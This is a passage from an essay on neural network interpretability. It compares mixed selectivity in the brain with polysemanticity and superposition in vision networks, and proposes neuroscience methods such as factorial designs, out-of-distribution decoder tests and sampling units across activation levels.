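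Mixing doesn't have to be useful in the brain either. Any neuron that sums several inputs can end up mixed, and Orhan and Ma suggested that some linear mixing is a by-product of other computations. The recordings can show that an animal performs well with mixed neurons, but not that it would perform worse without them.

The amount of mixing depends on training and on the constraints a system faces, so mixed selectivity in brains doesn't show that polysemanticity can't be removed from artificial networks. Artificial units specialised when Whittington and colleagues required non-negative activations and penalised both activity and large weights. Superposition can also change during training. Bereska and colleagues found that their measure of superposition dropped sharply when a network that had memorised its examples began to learn the general rule behind them.

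These networks were small and had simple tasks. A large vision network might lose accuracy if its designers forced each unit to represent one feature. Someone would have to train such networks to find out, because brains differ from them in too many other ways to answer the question.

### What can interpretability researchers borrow?

Findings about the brain may not apply to vision networks, but many of the methods used to study it do. One is the factorial design, which presents features both separately and in combination, as in the test proposed in the previous section. The image pairs of Klotz and colleagues come close to this design, but changing one property at a time can't show whether two properties interact. To test that, they could make four versions of each bird, combining a plain or striped belly with a short or long beak.

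Researchers can also test a decoder under conditions absent from its training data, as Bernardi and colleagues did. For example, they could train a decoder to detect stripes on some bird species and test it on others. If it fails, it may have relied on the colours or shape of a particular species, even if it performed well on new photographs of the species in its training set. This method only works for properties that someone has thought to name, so it complements sparse autoencoders, which can help researchers find unexpected ones.

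Finally, a neuron's tuning includes its weak responses, and researchers could also examine units over their whole range of activation, as Gorton did for directions in InceptionV1. Sampling 20 random images from each of ten activation levels would take only 200 images per unit. In a layer with negative activations, the lowest levels matter too, because the unit may represent something different there. The matching method of Klotz and colleagues deliberately records only whether a direction is active, which makes comparison with labels easier but hides any change of meaning between weak and strong activations.
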